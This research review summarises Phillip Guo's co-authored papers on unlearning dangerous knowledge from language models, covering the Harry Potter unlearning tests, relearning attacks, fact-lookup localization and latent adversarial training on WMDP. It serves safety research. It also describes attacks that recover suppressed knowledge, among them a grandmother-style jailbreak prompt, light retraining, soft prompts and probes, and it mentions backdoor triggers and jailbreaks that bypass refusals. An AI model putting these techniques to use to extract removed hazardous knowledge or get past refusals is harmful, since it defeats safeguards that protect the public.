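# Phillip Guo on whether unlearning can remove dangerous knowledge from language models

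## What has Guo argued about unlearning, and how can removal be tested?

Phillip Guo is an early-career AI safety researcher who in 2024 co-wrote three papers on removing knowledge from language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn by predicting the next word across enormous amounts of text. The papers' shared claim is that training a model to stop saying something usually leaves the knowledge inside it, where someone who tries hard enough can recover it. Removal goes deeper when the training changes the parts of the model that look up the fact, or when it requires the model to behave well while someone deliberately disturbs its internal states.

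Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or abilities and keeps the rest. The developer assembles a forget set of text the model should lose, such as research papers on making viruses more transmissible, and a retain set of text it should keep, which can be as broad as a sample of Wikipedia. Training then lowers the model's performance on the forget set while holding it steady on the retain set. The developer could instead train a new model without the unwanted text, but that costs far too much for most purposes. Early work on unlearning mostly concerned privacy, where somebody wants particular records removed, while safety work aims to remove whole areas of expertise.

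A model's knowledge is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. When the model reads a prompt, the weights turn it, layer by layer, into internal activations, and the last of these determine the next word. After unlearning, a model may fail to give an answer because its weights no longer carry the information, or because they still carry it and the new training has only steered the output elsewhere. The two cases look the same in a chat window. Testers can tell them apart by rewording the question, reading the activations directly or training the model a little further. Much of the debate about unlearning is therefore about how to test for removal.

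The usual benchmark for dangerous knowledge is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy). In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published 3,668 four-option questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, so blind guessing scores 25%. Because publishing real weapons questions would be hazardous, they asked instead about precursors to the most dangerous material, topics related to it and components of it. To check whether these questions were a good proxy, the team used 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive. A model scored about the same on those as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. This is encouraging, but the check covers only one small model and one unlearning method.

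WMDP is also a proxy because knowledge is only part of building a weapon. Li and colleagues think a low score probably means that a model lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, while a model with a high score may still be unable to put the steps together. When testing unlearning, the inference from a low score is the less reliable of the two, because a model whose knowledge is merely hidden will also score low. Li and colleagues also left out the case where someone downloads an open model and teaches it the material again. Researchers still use the benchmark. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) scores a new unlearning method on it.

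### Guo's papers and what they commit Guo to

Guo studied the internals of models before working on unlearning. *Representation Engineering* (2023), which Guo wrote with Andy Zou and nineteen others, presents methods for reading and adjusting patterns of activation rather than single neurons or circuits. Its applications include honesty and knowledge editing. In the same year, Guo, James Campbell and Richard Ren studied which parts of a Llama model produce lies when it is instructed to lie.

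The first of the three unlearning papers, *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024), appeared in February 2024 and tested one well-known unlearned model. Guo is joint first author with Aengus Lynch and Aidan Ewart, and a coin flip settled the order of their names. The second paper appeared in July, with Guo third of eleven authors. It covers targeted latent adversarial training, the method that perturbs a model's activations during training, and was published in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. Guo is first author of the third paper, which appeared in October and covers editing the layers that look up facts. It grew out of a workshop paper, *Robust Unlearning via Mechanistic Localizations* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024), and was presented at the ICML conference in 2025.

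Guo does not seem to have published a personal statement of this position, in an essay, a blog post or anywhere else. Hugging Face's *Phillip Guo*, a profile page on the model-sharing site, gives only the interests "Interp, Unlearning, Editing". dblp's *Phillip Guo*, a publication list current to December 2025, has nothing later than the two 2025 versions. Any view attributed to Guo is therefore a reconstruction from joint work, and parts of it may belong more to a co-author. (Ewart's name is on all three papers as well.)

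The papers' claims are weaker than the thesis that localized editing or latent training is *needed* for real removal. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025) write that interpretability "can improve the precision and effectiveness of editing and unlearning", and that certain localized edits make unlearning "more robust to various attacks". Lynch and colleagues conclude that training on a model's behaviour is "not always sufficient to remove undesirable latent capabilities", which leaves room for cases where such training works.

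### Eight tests of the Harry Potter model

The model they tested came from Microsoft, where Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, tried to make Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model from Meta, forget the Harry Potter books. The obvious method, penalizing the model whenever it predicts the text correctly, works badly. If Harry is introducing himself and the next word is "Harry", the penalty damages the model's knowledge of how people say their names and removes little of its knowledge of the books.

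So they asked what a model that had never read the books would have predicted at each point. To estimate this they first trained a copy of the model further on the books, until it brought up Harry Potter at the slightest excuse. Any word to which the copy gave a higher score than the original did was suspect, and they marked it down:

*generic score = original score − 5 × max(0, copy's score − original score)*

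This alone was not enough, because a name like Hermione in the passage already leads the original model to assign nearly all the probability to the real continuation. They therefore had GPT-4 help compile a dictionary of about 1,500 names and phrases with generic substitutes ("Hogwarts" becomes "Mystic Academy"), and took the original model's scores from the passage with the substitutes in place. Finally, they trained the model to produce the resulting generic predictions when given the real text of the books. This last step took about one GPU-hour, compared with the 184,000 Meta used for the original training.

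Eldan and Russinovich's main measure of success was a score called Familiarity. The model continues a few hundred Harry Potter passages, and GPT-4 checks each continuation for references that the prompt did not contain. A detail unique to the books counts 1, something typical of their themes counts 0.2, and the average is the score. Eldan and Russinovich found that unlearning reduced it from 0.290 to 0.007, with only small losses on general benchmarks. When Lynch and colleagues ran the metric themselves, the score fell less, to about 0.09, which was 77% below the original model's.

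Eldan and Russinovich did not consider this conclusive. They had found leaks themselves, and the unlearned model could still supply the word "Mudblood". They compared checking for unlearning to jailbreaking, and they released the model so that others could attack it. Such attacks were rare at the time. Lynch and colleagues surveyed seventeen earlier papers and found none that tested with questions in other languages or jailbreak prompts, and only one that tested what further training brings back.

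Some of the eight tests favoured the method. When Lynch and colleagues translated the prompts into Spanish and Russian, the unlearned model still scored below the original, though Llama-2 is so weak in those languages that the comparison cannot show much. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports a counterexample, in which a model correctly explained in Russian who Harry Potter and Dumbledore are after Harry Potter unlearning. The two results do not really conflict, because a model's average score over many passages can drop while it still answers direct questions correctly. The method also beat the simplest alternative, prompting the original model to behave as though it had never heard of Harry Potter. That prompt lowered the original's Familiarity, but not to the unlearned model's level.

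Prompts designed to bring the knowledge back modestly raised the unlearned model's Familiarity. One of the two jailbreaks told the model that it knew everything about the series, and the other asked for help on behalf of a user whose grandmother used to read the books aloud. Other prompts put either the opening lines of the first book or a general summary of the series before the question. In each case, the unlearned model's Familiarity rose both in absolute terms and relative to the original model's, as one would expect if part of the knowledge had been suppressed.

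Further training restored more of the knowledge. To imitate an attacker with little computing power, the team retrained both models on excerpts from the first three books, adjusting only a small set of added weights. They tried 800 sentences, about 1% of the series, and then 8,000, about 10%. With 8,000 sentences, the unlearned model's Familiarity came close to the original model's level before any retraining, but remained below the original's level after the same retraining.

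The strongest evidence that the unlearned model still knew the books came from changing the type of question. The team used GPT-4 to write 1,239 trivia questions about the series. On questions with two options, most of the gap between the unlearned and original models disappeared. On questions that called for a short written answer, the unlearned model did slightly better than the original.

They then used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from a model's activations. On easy trivia questions, a probe identified the right answer as accurately from the unlearned model as from the original, and more accurately than the original model answered the questions itself. On hard questions, there was a small gap between the two models. Probes trained without labelled answers gave similar results on easy questions but were erratic from layer to layer. The wrong options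 in the easy questions were less plausible and less closely tied to the books, so a good score on them shows that the associations survive more than it shows detailed recall. The small gap on the hard questions is better evidence that the knowledge survives.

The eighth test measured unintended damage to related knowledge. The model's familiarity fell in four of five related domains, including English mythology and the production of the Harry Potter films. The general benchmarks in the original paper could not have caught this because they contain hardly anything close to the subject. The model also kept much of the knowledge it was supposed to lose.

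Lynch and colleagues suggest that unlearning looked much more successful on Familiarity than on the other tests because the metric matched the unlearning method too closely. To score on Familiarity, a model must continue a story using words peculiar to Harry Potter, and the unlearning had trained it to avoid exactly those words when continuing that kind of text. Answering "A" or "B" requires no such words. Short-answer questions often do require a name from the books, so the change from continuing a passage to answering a question seems to have mattered more there than the vocabulary. Familiarity therefore measured how the model continued text, and a model could score low while still knowing the books.

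### Retraining on some facts and testing others

The fine-tuning test's score alone doesn't show how much knowledge was already in the model and how much the fine-tuning taught it. For example, if a model talks more about Harry Potter after being trained on 8,000 sentences of Harry Potter, the training may have uncovered old knowledge, added new knowledge, or both.

Deeb and Roger (2024) found a way around this problem in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, starting with a strict definition of removal. For example, information about whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949 is gone only if the weights after unlearning would have been the same, apart from the randomness of training, had the true answer been the other year. Formally, the mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer must be zero: *I(U(θ); Y) = 0*,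 where *θ* is the weights before unlearning, *U* is the unlearning process and *Y* is the answer.

Nobody can compute that quantity for a real model, so they estimate it with an attack:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that have nothing to do with one another, so that learning some of them gives no help in guessing the rest.
2. Unlearn all of them.
3. Retrain the model on four fifths of them (628 facts in the main experiments).
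4. Test it on the remaining fifth (157 facts), which the retraining never touched.

If the unlearning only taught the model to withhold facts of this kind, retraining on the 628 facts undoes the withholding in general, and the model recovers the other 157 too. If the unlearning had removed the information from the weights, retraining could not recover the held-out facts, because knowing the year Juan Carlos became king of Spain, for example, doesn't help with working out when Pac-Man came out. Any recovery on the held-out facts must therefore come from information still in the weights.

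All of this depends on the facts being independent, and Deeb and Roger worked to ensure this. The published WMDP was unsuitable because it has near-duplicates and groups of questions that test a single skill, so they filtered its 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions down to 785. They also used dates of twentieth-century events, school and university exam questions sorted into unrelated subjects, and invented people with random birthdays. To check independence directly, they trained a model that had never seen the birthdays on four fifths of them. It scored at most 31.2% on the rest, not far above guessing.

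They ran the test on Llama 3 8B with three kinds of unlearning: training that penalizes correct predictions on the forget set, training on wrong answers, and RMU, the method from the WMDP paper, which scrambles the model's activations on hazardous text. The main results allow the model to lose at most 5% of its accuracy on retained material, so that unlearning can't succeed just by damaging the model. The unlearning used plain prose, while the retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions, so the method had to affect the model's knowledge of the fact and not just one wording of it.

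For everything the model had learned in its original training, the attack recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. Guessing gives 25% accuracy on such questions, so even complete removal would not bring the figure to zero, but 88% is still a very poor result for methods meant to remove information. The need to preserve other abilities does not explain this result, because on the event dates, RMU strong enough to cut accuracy on the retained material to 25% still left the forgotten dates largely recoverable. Later experiments by other people had similar results. The progress report *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective* describes hundreds of small trials in which fine-tuning typically restored the forgotten material almost at once.

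The birthdays were an exception for two of the three methods. The model had learned them in a short extra round of training just before the unlearning, and the recovery rate stayed below 35%, about what guessing would give. With RMU, the third method, the facts still came back. An early version of the paper reported recovery on this set too, but the set listed some names twice with different birthdays, and the result changed once Deeb and Roger fixed the error. They suspect that a short extra round of training leaves shallow traces that are easy to remove. If they are right, the common and convenient design of teaching a model invented facts and then removing them will make unlearning look more reliable than it is for knowledge learned in the original training.

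A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the information may still be in the model. If the model hid each fact by a separate mechanism in a separate place, retraining on some facts might not recover the others. Deeb and Roger tested retraining on a model built to hide facts. They trained birthdays into the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half, while making the model keep other birthdays. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%. They caution that naturally occurring hiding might behave differently.

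They also concede that safety does not strictly require complete removal, since information that is hard enough to reach may be safe enough. They ask for it anyway because it is very difficult to measure how hard information is to reach, and people who have tried to measure resistance to jailbreaks have tended to overestimate it. The test cannot easily cover skills such as writing code, which do not split into independent pieces the way birthdays and dates do, because practice on any part of a skill helps with the rest.

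## Does editing the layers that look up a fact remove it?

If training on outputs leaves facts in the weights, a natural remedy is to look for the parts of the model that store or use some knowledge and change only those. Researchers call this localization. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo and colleagues argue that unlearning is more robust when it targets the layers that look up a fact. They find that targeting the parts with the most influence on the answer often works no better than training the whole model.

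Suppose a model is given "Fact: LeBron James plays the sport of" and predicts "basketball". Each of its layers contains attention heads, which carry information from one word to another, and an MLP, which processes each word's activations separately. Earlier research on older models, by Neel Nanda, Mor Geva and others, divided the recall of such a fact into stages. The model first joins the pieces of the name into a representation of one person. In the next stage, called fact lookup, MLPs in the early layers add facts about him, including his sport. In the last stage, called attribute extraction, later heads and MLPs pick out the sport, because it is needed to complete the prompt, and turn it into the next word.

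A developer who wants the model to stop saying "basketball" could edit either lookup or extraction. Editing extraction leaves "basketball" in the model's representation of James, where other components may still retrieve it if the question is worded differently. Editing lookup keeps the sport out of the representation altogether, so Guo and colleagues expected edits to the lookup layers to hold up better against rewording and retraining.

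### Finding the lookup layers

Most automated localization methods rank a model's parts by their effect on its final output, so Guo and colleagues call them output tracing. The best known is causal tracing. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", to which a model answers "Seattle" with probability 0.923. Adding random noise to the model's representation of the name cuts this to 0.001. The researcher then copies the original activations back in at one place and records how much of the probability returns:

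*tracing effect = p(Seattle | noisy name, restored activations) − p(Seattle | noisy name)*

Attribution patching is a faster approximation of the same kind of measurement. Guo and colleagues reasoned that both methods should favour the parts of the model that extract a fact over those that look it up, because the extraction parts act strongly and directly on the answer, while lookup is spread across several MLPs.

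Attribution patching did favour extraction. For one set of 16 facts, it selected 60% of the parameters in the extraction MLPs and 9% of those in the lookup MLPs. Causal tracing selected 30% and 36% respectively, and on one of the three models it clearly highlighted some early lookup layers. It is therefore hard to explain causal tracing's poor later results just by saying that it missed the lookup layers.

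To find the layers that look up an athlete's sport, Guo and colleagues trained probes to read the sport from the activations after each layer. The probes' accuracy rose steeply between layers 2 and 7 of Gemma-7B, and between layers 2 and 8 of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, so they treated the MLPs in those layers as the lookup layers. They left out some attention heads after layer 2 that also affected how the model represented the sport.

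Probes of this kind need a small set of possible answers, which the second dataset, CounterFact, does not have. It contains assorted facts, such as the city where a landmark stands, each paired with a false alternative. The team instead used path patching, which corrupts the signal passing from one component to another and measures the change in the answer. They first found the components that act directly on the answer and treated these as the extraction parts. They then selected the MLPs that had the largest effect through those parts. This method also selects components by their effect on the final answer, so on CounterFact it differs less from output tracing than the two names suggest.

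### Training only the chosen layers

For editing, the team trained the selected parts on a sum of three losses:

*L = λ₁ L_injection + λ₂ L_retain + λ₃ L_SFT*

The injection term rewards a chosen false answer, such as "golf" for a basketball player. The retain term rewards correct answers to the facts the model should keep, and the last term rewards ordinary prediction on the Pile, a large collection of general text. The weights λ balance the terms. For unlearning without a replacement answer, a penalty based on log(1 − p) replaces the injection term, where p is the probability of the correct sport. Simply penalizing correct predictions would keep pushing p down, far below its level in a model that had never learned the fact.

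The sports data covers 1,567 athletes in basketball, baseball and football. In one task the model had to unlearn the sport of every basketball player. The table shows how often it still gave the right answer for these players, first on the prompt used in training and then on multiple-choice questions with four sports. It also shows the model's accuracy on the other athletes.

| Parts trained | Training prompt | Multiple choice | Other athletes |
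|---|---|---|---|
| Fact lookup | 0.002 | 0.110 | 0.995 |
| Whole model | 0.000 | 0.196 | 0.985 |
| All MLPs | 0.000 | 0.279 | 0.994 |
| Attribution patching | 0.000 | 0.767 | 1.000 |
| Random parts | 0.952 | 0.822 | 0.980 |
| Causal tracing | 0.201 | 0.849 | 0.998 |

The clearest example of shallow unlearning is the model edited using attribution patching. It never said "basketball" on the training prompt, yet it chose the right sport on 77% of the multiple-choice questions. The model edited using causal tracing chose the right sport even more often, but it also still gave the right answer a fifth of the time on the training prompt, so its failure is partly due to incomplete unlearning.

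The gap between editing the fact-lookup layers and training the whole model is much smaller, and harder to interpret. Guessing among four sports would be right 25% of the time, and both models scored below that. A model that had only lost the information should score about 25%, so both seem to have learned to avoid the right answer. The fact-lookup model avoided it more often in the new format, but that doesn't necessarily mean the facts were removed more thoroughly. The fact-lookup model also scored highest on a general knowledge benchmark, at 0.613 against 0.595 for whole-model training.

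A second task, which gave each of 16 or 64 randomly chosen athletes a false sport, provides stronger evidence. Almost all the methods taught the model the false answers on the training prompt. Only the lookup edit carried over much to multiple choice, where the model gave the false sport over 40 percentage points more often than after any other edit. On CounterFact, lookup edits also carried over best to multiple choice and changed fewer answers about similar subjects. They did best on reworded prompts too, except when the team edited 64 facts in four batches, where training random parts of the model did better.

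Editing the fact-lookup layers keeps its advantage when the edits are the same size. In a separate experiment, Guo and colleagues switched off individual weights instead of adjusting them, and compared methods at equal numbers of disabled weights. Output tracing needed fewer disabled weights to suppress the answer on the training prompt, but only the lookup edit also worked on multiple-choice questions. *Robust Knowledge Unlearning via Mechanistic Localizations*, the workshop version, likewise reports in its abstract that automated methods achieved unlearning with smaller edits that were much less robust. This would be expected if those edits mainly blocked the route from the fact to the answer.

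The team then adapted Deeb and Roger's split test, retraining the models on the true sports of half the edited athletes and testing them on the other half. The models recovered up to 63% of the forgotten answers after output-tracing edits, but only about 20% after lookup edits. A random guess among the three sports would be right a third of the time, so the model with lookup edits was still mostly giving the false sports it had been taught. The lookup edit survived the retraining, but this does not establish that the true answers were removed from the weights.

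### How much the evidence supports fact lookup

In the appendix, Guo and colleagues report that training the whole model, all the MLPs, random MLPs or random parts gave relearning results "competitive" with fact lookup. A developer who ignored localization would have done nearly as well on this test. The 63% figure is therefore better evidence against output tracing than for fact lookup.

The other tasks couldn't settle the question either. When the team changed every basketball player's sport to golf in the model, retraining it on half of the players completely restored the correct sport for the rest, whichever parts of the model the original edit had changed. Those players all share one correct answer, so a model that relearns it for some of them applies it to the others. On CounterFact, retraining recovered at most 7% after any edit, which leaves almost no difference between the edits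 to measure.

Another attack used soft prompts, which are artificial inputs that the attacker optimizes to draw out known answers and then tries on held-out facts. It mostly failed against every method. The exception was Gemma-2-9B on the sports task, where the attack recovered over 60% after output-tracing edits and under 40% after lookup edits. But training all the MLPs or the whole model also kept recovery under 40%.

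The most direct evidence about the inside of the model comes from probes that Guo and colleagues trained on athletes whose sports they had not edited, then applied to the edited athletes. After output-tracing edits, the probes found the original sport in early layers with almost 100% accuracy. After lookup edits, they found it least often and detected the false sport earlier in the network. On Gemma-2-9B, however, training the whole model, all MLPs or random MLPs did about as well as the lookup edits.

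The probes are only partly an independent check, because the team also used probes to choose the lookup layers for this task. The team selected the layers where the sport becomes readable and trained them to produce a different sport, so a change in the probe results there is unsurprising. When all the edits are in later layers, activations in the early layers cannot change, so a probe there must still find the original sport. This confirms that the information is present, but it doesn't show whether the lookup edit removed the fact or left it in a form that a simple probe cannot read. The multiple-choice results are a better check because the team didn't use them to choose the layers.

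None of the experiments in the 2024 preprint involves hazardous knowledge, and the abstract of the ICML version names only the same two datasets. But in a lay summary for the conference, Guo and colleagues present the method as a way to "surgically remove harmful knowledge". An athlete's sport is a single attribute that the model retrieves from a name, whereas knowing how to make a virus more transmissible involves many connected facts and procedures. It is an open question whether these all pass through a few identifiable layers. In the same summary, Guo and colleagues dismiss adversarial training as "weak against basic attacks", although Guo's July 2024 paper is about a form of it.

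### Does it matter which weights change?

Research before Guo's paper had already cast doubt on the idea that finding a fact helps with editing it. Hase and colleagues took 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, and used causal tracing to estimate where each was stored. They then rewrote the facts with ROME, a method that makes a small change to one MLP, and compared the edit's success at each layer with the tracing result there. At layer 6, the layer ROME normally edits in this model, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Tracing predicted success somewhat better in a version of the task designed to resemble causal tracing, but editing an early-to-middle MLP regardless of the tracing results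 still worked best.

Guo and colleagues reply that "not all localization techniques are equal". Their results confirm that output tracing is a poor guide, and they defend only localization based on the stages of recall. The two papers are compatible, because Hase and colleagues did not test lookup layers found this way. They also mainly measured whether the model gave the new answer, and did not try to bring the old one back. Their best-performing layers even lie in roughly the region where Guo and colleagues locate lookup, so any block of early MLPs might work, without probes or path patching. Guo and colleagues compared their method with random MLPs and with all MLPs, but not with an early block chosen by rule of thumb.

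A localized edit can also fail because it targets the wrong parameters. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, ruled this out by choosing in advance which parameters would hold the knowledge. They used Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo2-7B and a set of questions about invented authors. After teaching each model the answers it should keep, they picked a random 10% of its value vectors, the parts of an MLP that determine what it adds to the activations. They taught the model the answers to be forgotten by changing only those vectors. Then they unlearned these answers by changing either the same vectors or a different random 10%. Under four unlearning methods, the two choices showed no statistically significant difference in the trade-off between forgetting and keeping other knowledge, with every p-value above 0.3.

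This is strong evidence against the idea that other knowledge is protected because the edits target the right weights. It has less bearing on robustness, because Lee and colleagues did not retrain the models afterwards. When they edited the wrong vectors, the weights that had learned the answers stayed intact, even though the model no longer gave those answers. The equal scores fit Guo's wider argument that tests of output can miss hidden knowledge. The experiment also scattered the knowledge at random through the MLPs, so it does not test lookup layers.

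In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) tested unlearning using both known storage locations and an attack. They divided 1,200 invented people into six groups and assigned each group a random 5% of the weights, drawn from most of the model. They then continued training OLMo models of one and seven billion parameters on texts about these people, allowing each group's texts to change only that group's weights. They could then score how well an unlearning method's changes matched the correct weights, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO scored highest of three existing methods, at 0.515. An "oracle" method that was given the correct weights scored 0.915.

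Next they trained the unlearned models on other people's personal details and repeatedly prompted them for the forgotten details. The oracle's models leaked the fewest email addresses. On phone and driver's license numbers, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the oracle did, even though its edits were poorly aimed. The email result supports the view that well-aimed edits are harder to undo, but the oracle and SimNPO used different training objectives, so aim may not explain the whole difference. A cleaner test would use the same objective on the right weights and on the wrong ones, as Lee and colleagues did, and then retrain both models.

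Like Lee and colleagues' experiment, LACUNA tests whether location matters, but doesn't test lookup layers in particular. One of the existing methods it tests, AlphaEdit, edits early-to-middle MLPs and was the worst at forgetting. This is weak evidence about Guo's approach, because Boglioni and colleagues placed the facts at random across nearly all the layers. They also acknowledge that ordinary models may not store knowledge in compact places.

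How much an edit damages other knowledge may depend more on entanglement, the degree to which a model uses the same internal structure for what it should forget and what it should keep. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six small models on English Wikipedia. They separated biology from other subjects to different degrees, using a technique from *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) that steers chosen knowledge into designated weights during pretraining. At the same level of forgetting, two unlearning methods did about a quarter as much damage to other knowledge in the best-separated models as in the least-separated one. With a third method, the damage was about three quarters as great, and the error ranges overlapped.

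Wybitul and colleagues count Guo's paper among the controlled tests of localization and treat entanglement as a separate question. But their training technique affects both, because it gives biology its own weights and also separates it from other subjects. They acknowledge that they could not change entanglement alone. They did not test lookup layers or relearning, but their experiment suggests that choosing the right layers can only partly limit side effects if the model has mixed the knowledge being removed with other knowledge.

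Another objection is that evidence about where a model does something may go out of date as soon as training begins. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked circuits in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B while fine-tuning the models. Circuits are small networks of components that account for a model's behaviour on a task. The attention components in these circuits changed a great deal and the MLP components much less. On tasks such as arithmetic, training only the 800 components in the original circuit worked no better than training 800 random ones.

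They also tried unlearning the biology part of WMDP, the only one of these localization tests to use hazardous knowledge. Afterwards, the models' error rate was 73.6% when unlearning was restricted to the circuit's components, 71.6% when it was restricted to random components, and 68.5% when it could change any component. Guessing would give 75%. Choosing components by circuit rather than at random raised the error rate by two percentage points, and the experiment did not measure what retraining would restore. The circuits are also a form of output tracing, because a connection is included only if interfering with it changes the output.

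Chen and colleagues conclude that localization has an "illusion of effectiveness", because researchers mostly test it on factual knowledge, which depends on the slow-moving MLPs. This is fairly good news for Guo's purposes, because the lookup layers are all MLPs and someone trying to remove facts needs the evidence to hold only for facts.

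## Does training against internal perturbations remove hazardous knowledge?

Before editing the lookup layers, a developer must find where the model looks up a fact, which is hard for a subject as broad as virology. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, July 2024) tests an approach that doesn't require this search. The researchers pushed a model's activations towards the unwanted behaviour while training it to behave well anyway. To unlearn hazardous knowledge, they added this step to two existing methods, gradient ascent and RMU.

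### How RMU scrambles hazardous text

Li and colleagues based RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) on representation engineering, the subject of Guo's 2023 paper with Andy Zou. An earlier version, CUT, compared the model's activations when it was told "You are a novice" at a hazardous topic with its activations when it was told "You are an expert." CUT then pushed the activations on hazardous text in the novice direction. RMU pushes them in a random direction instead.

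The developer chooses a layer, draws a random vector *u* of length 1 and keeps it fixed throughout training. On hazardous text, training pulls the activations at that layer towards a multiple of *u*. On ordinary text, it keeps them close to those of a frozen copy of the original model:

*L = ‖M(hazardous text) − c·u‖² + α ‖M(ordinary text) − M_frozen(ordinary text)‖²*

Here *M* is the activations at the chosen layer, *c* sets how far training pushes them, and *α* sets how strongly training protects ordinary text. For Zephyr-7B, a small open model, *c* is 6.5 and *α* is 1,200. Training changes only the MLPs in the chosen layer and the two layers before it. The later layers then receive much the same meaningless signal for any hazardous question, and the model tends to produce gibberish.

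This formula doesn't refer to the model's answers, so RMU isn't output-level unlearning. That makes it a good test of whether targeting a model's internals is enough to remove knowledge.

### Training against an adversary inside the model

Ordinary adversarial training looks for prompts that make a model misbehave and trains it to behave well on them, but it may not protect against different kinds of prompts. Latent adversarial training (LAT) instead looks for changes to the model's internal activations that make it misbehave, and trains it to behave well despite them. Sheshadri and colleagues expected this to work better because activations represent concepts more abstractly than words do.

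To describe the method, they split the model into two parts. The first, *f*, turns a prompt *x* into activations, and the second, *g*, turns the activations into an output. Each round of targeted LAT begins with an inner step, which leaves the weights alone and searches for a perturbation *δ*:

*choose δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, to minimize L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ)*

The unwanted output is *ỹ*, and the loss *L* is low when the model assigns that output a high probability. The inner step therefore finds the change in activations that best brings out the unwanted behaviour, and the limit *ε* stops that change from becoming too large. The outer step leaves the perturbation in place and adjusts the weights *θ* to favour the wanted output *y*:

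*choose θ to minimize L(g(f(x) + δ), y)*

Earlier, untargeted versions of LAT pushed the model away from the wanted output without specifying what it should output instead. The targeted version needs examples of the bad behaviour, which for hazardous knowledge are the texts in the forget set.

Gradient ascent, the simpler of the two methods, trains the model to get worse at predicting the forget set. Sheshadri and colleagues used the kind of log(1 − p) penalty that Guo later used on the sports facts, and also trained the model normally on Wikipedia text. When they added LAT, the inner step found the perturbation that made the hazardous text easiest to predict, and the outer step applied the penalty with that perturbation in place.

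With RMU, the inner step is the same, and the perturbation goes in just before the layer that RMU scrambles. The outer step trains the model so that its activations on hazardous text reach the random vector despite the perturbation. The size limit matters because the model failed to unlearn when the team inserted large perturbations two layers earlier.

Sheshadri and colleagues also tried targeted LAT on two other problems, in experiments that Guo did not lead. One was removing backdoors, which are secret phrases that someone has trained a model to treat as a signal to give harmful answers. Standard preference training helped little with five such models and strengthened the backdoor in one. With LAT added, the same training greatly weakened all five backdoors, even though the team did not know the phrases. The best argument for the method is probably that the perturbation stands in for an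 input the developer cannot guess.

The other problem was jailbreaks, prompts designed to bypass a model's refusals. On Llama-3-8B, the team combined LAT with a related kind of adversarial training. One attack, which supplies the start of the model's answer, succeeded 6.8% of the time, compared with 13.5% after refusal training alone. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 63.9% to 61.3%. The team could still find working jailbreaks by hand. Both results show that LAT also works on inputs the model did not see in training, but a model can refuse more reliably without losing any knowledge.

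### The WMDP experiment

Guo and Cindy Wu led the experiment on hazardous knowledge, which used Zephyr-7B and the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP. To test relearning, the team trained the model up to 20 times on the same two examples from the forget set and recorded its best WMDP score along the way. The table gives average accuracy over three runs. Guessing would score about 0.25 on WMDP. AGIEval is a second general test, based on exams written for people.

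| Model | MMLU | AGIEval | Biology | Cyber | Biology, retrained | Cyber, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.599 | 0.395 | 0.625 | 0.432 | – | – |
| Gradient ascent | 0.480 | 0.302 | 0.374 | 0.301 | 0.630 | 0.422 |
| Gradient ascent + LAT | 0.566 | 0.321 | 0.269 | 0.296 | 0.554 | 0.400 |
| RMU | 0.592 | 0.358 | 0.319 | 0.284 | 0.503 | 0.350 |
| RMU + LAT | 0.580 | 0.337 | 0.250 | 0.244 | 0.430 | 0.310 |

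Before any retraining, LAT improved both methods. With LAT, gradient ascent removed much more biology knowledge and did less damage, since the model kept most of its MMLU score. The model trained with RMU and LAT did no better than guessing on both subjects, and lost 1.2 points on MMLU and 2.1 on AGIEval.

Retraining on two examples then raised the WMDP scores by about 16 points on average. Two passages cannot teach a model the answers to hundreds of varied questions, so most of the recovered knowledge must still have been in the weights, both in the models trained with LAT and in the others.

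Sheshadri and colleagues report that relearning closed 74.7% of the gap between the unlearned and original models without LAT and 59.9% with it, and they conclude that LAT makes models more resistant. But these percentages also depend on each model's score before relearning. In cybersecurity, relearning raised both models' scores by 6.6 points, from 0.284 to 0.350 for RMU and from 0.244 to 0.310 for RMU with LAT. The original model scored 0.432, so the same gain closed 45% of the gap for RMU and 35% of the wider gap for RMU with LAT.

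The other comparisons are similar. Averaged over the two methods and two subjects, the models regained 15.7 points without LAT and 15.9 with it. On biology, the gradient ascent model regained 25.6 points without LAT and 28.5 with it. The model without LAT could hardly have regained more, though, because it was already back at the original model's score.

The final scores are a better guide for a developer. After retraining, they were between 2 and 8 points lower with LAT in all four comparisons. Some of these differences could be noise. For RMU on biology, the two averages differ by 7.3 points, with standard errors of 5.8 and 7.4. A model trained with LAT probably has somewhat less hazardous knowledge after a light attack, but the experiment provides little evidence that LAT slows relearning.

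Guo also led a smaller experiment on Harry Potter. The team strengthened Eldan and Russinovich's method with a penalty for predicting the original books, then added LAT. This lowered the Familiarity score under all five kinds of prompt. When the prompt included a summary of the series, the score fell from 0.116 to 0.039. MMLU fell by 1.7 points. However, the team did not test the new model with trivia questions, probes or retraining, which had shown that Eldan and Russinovich's original model retained knowledge of the books.

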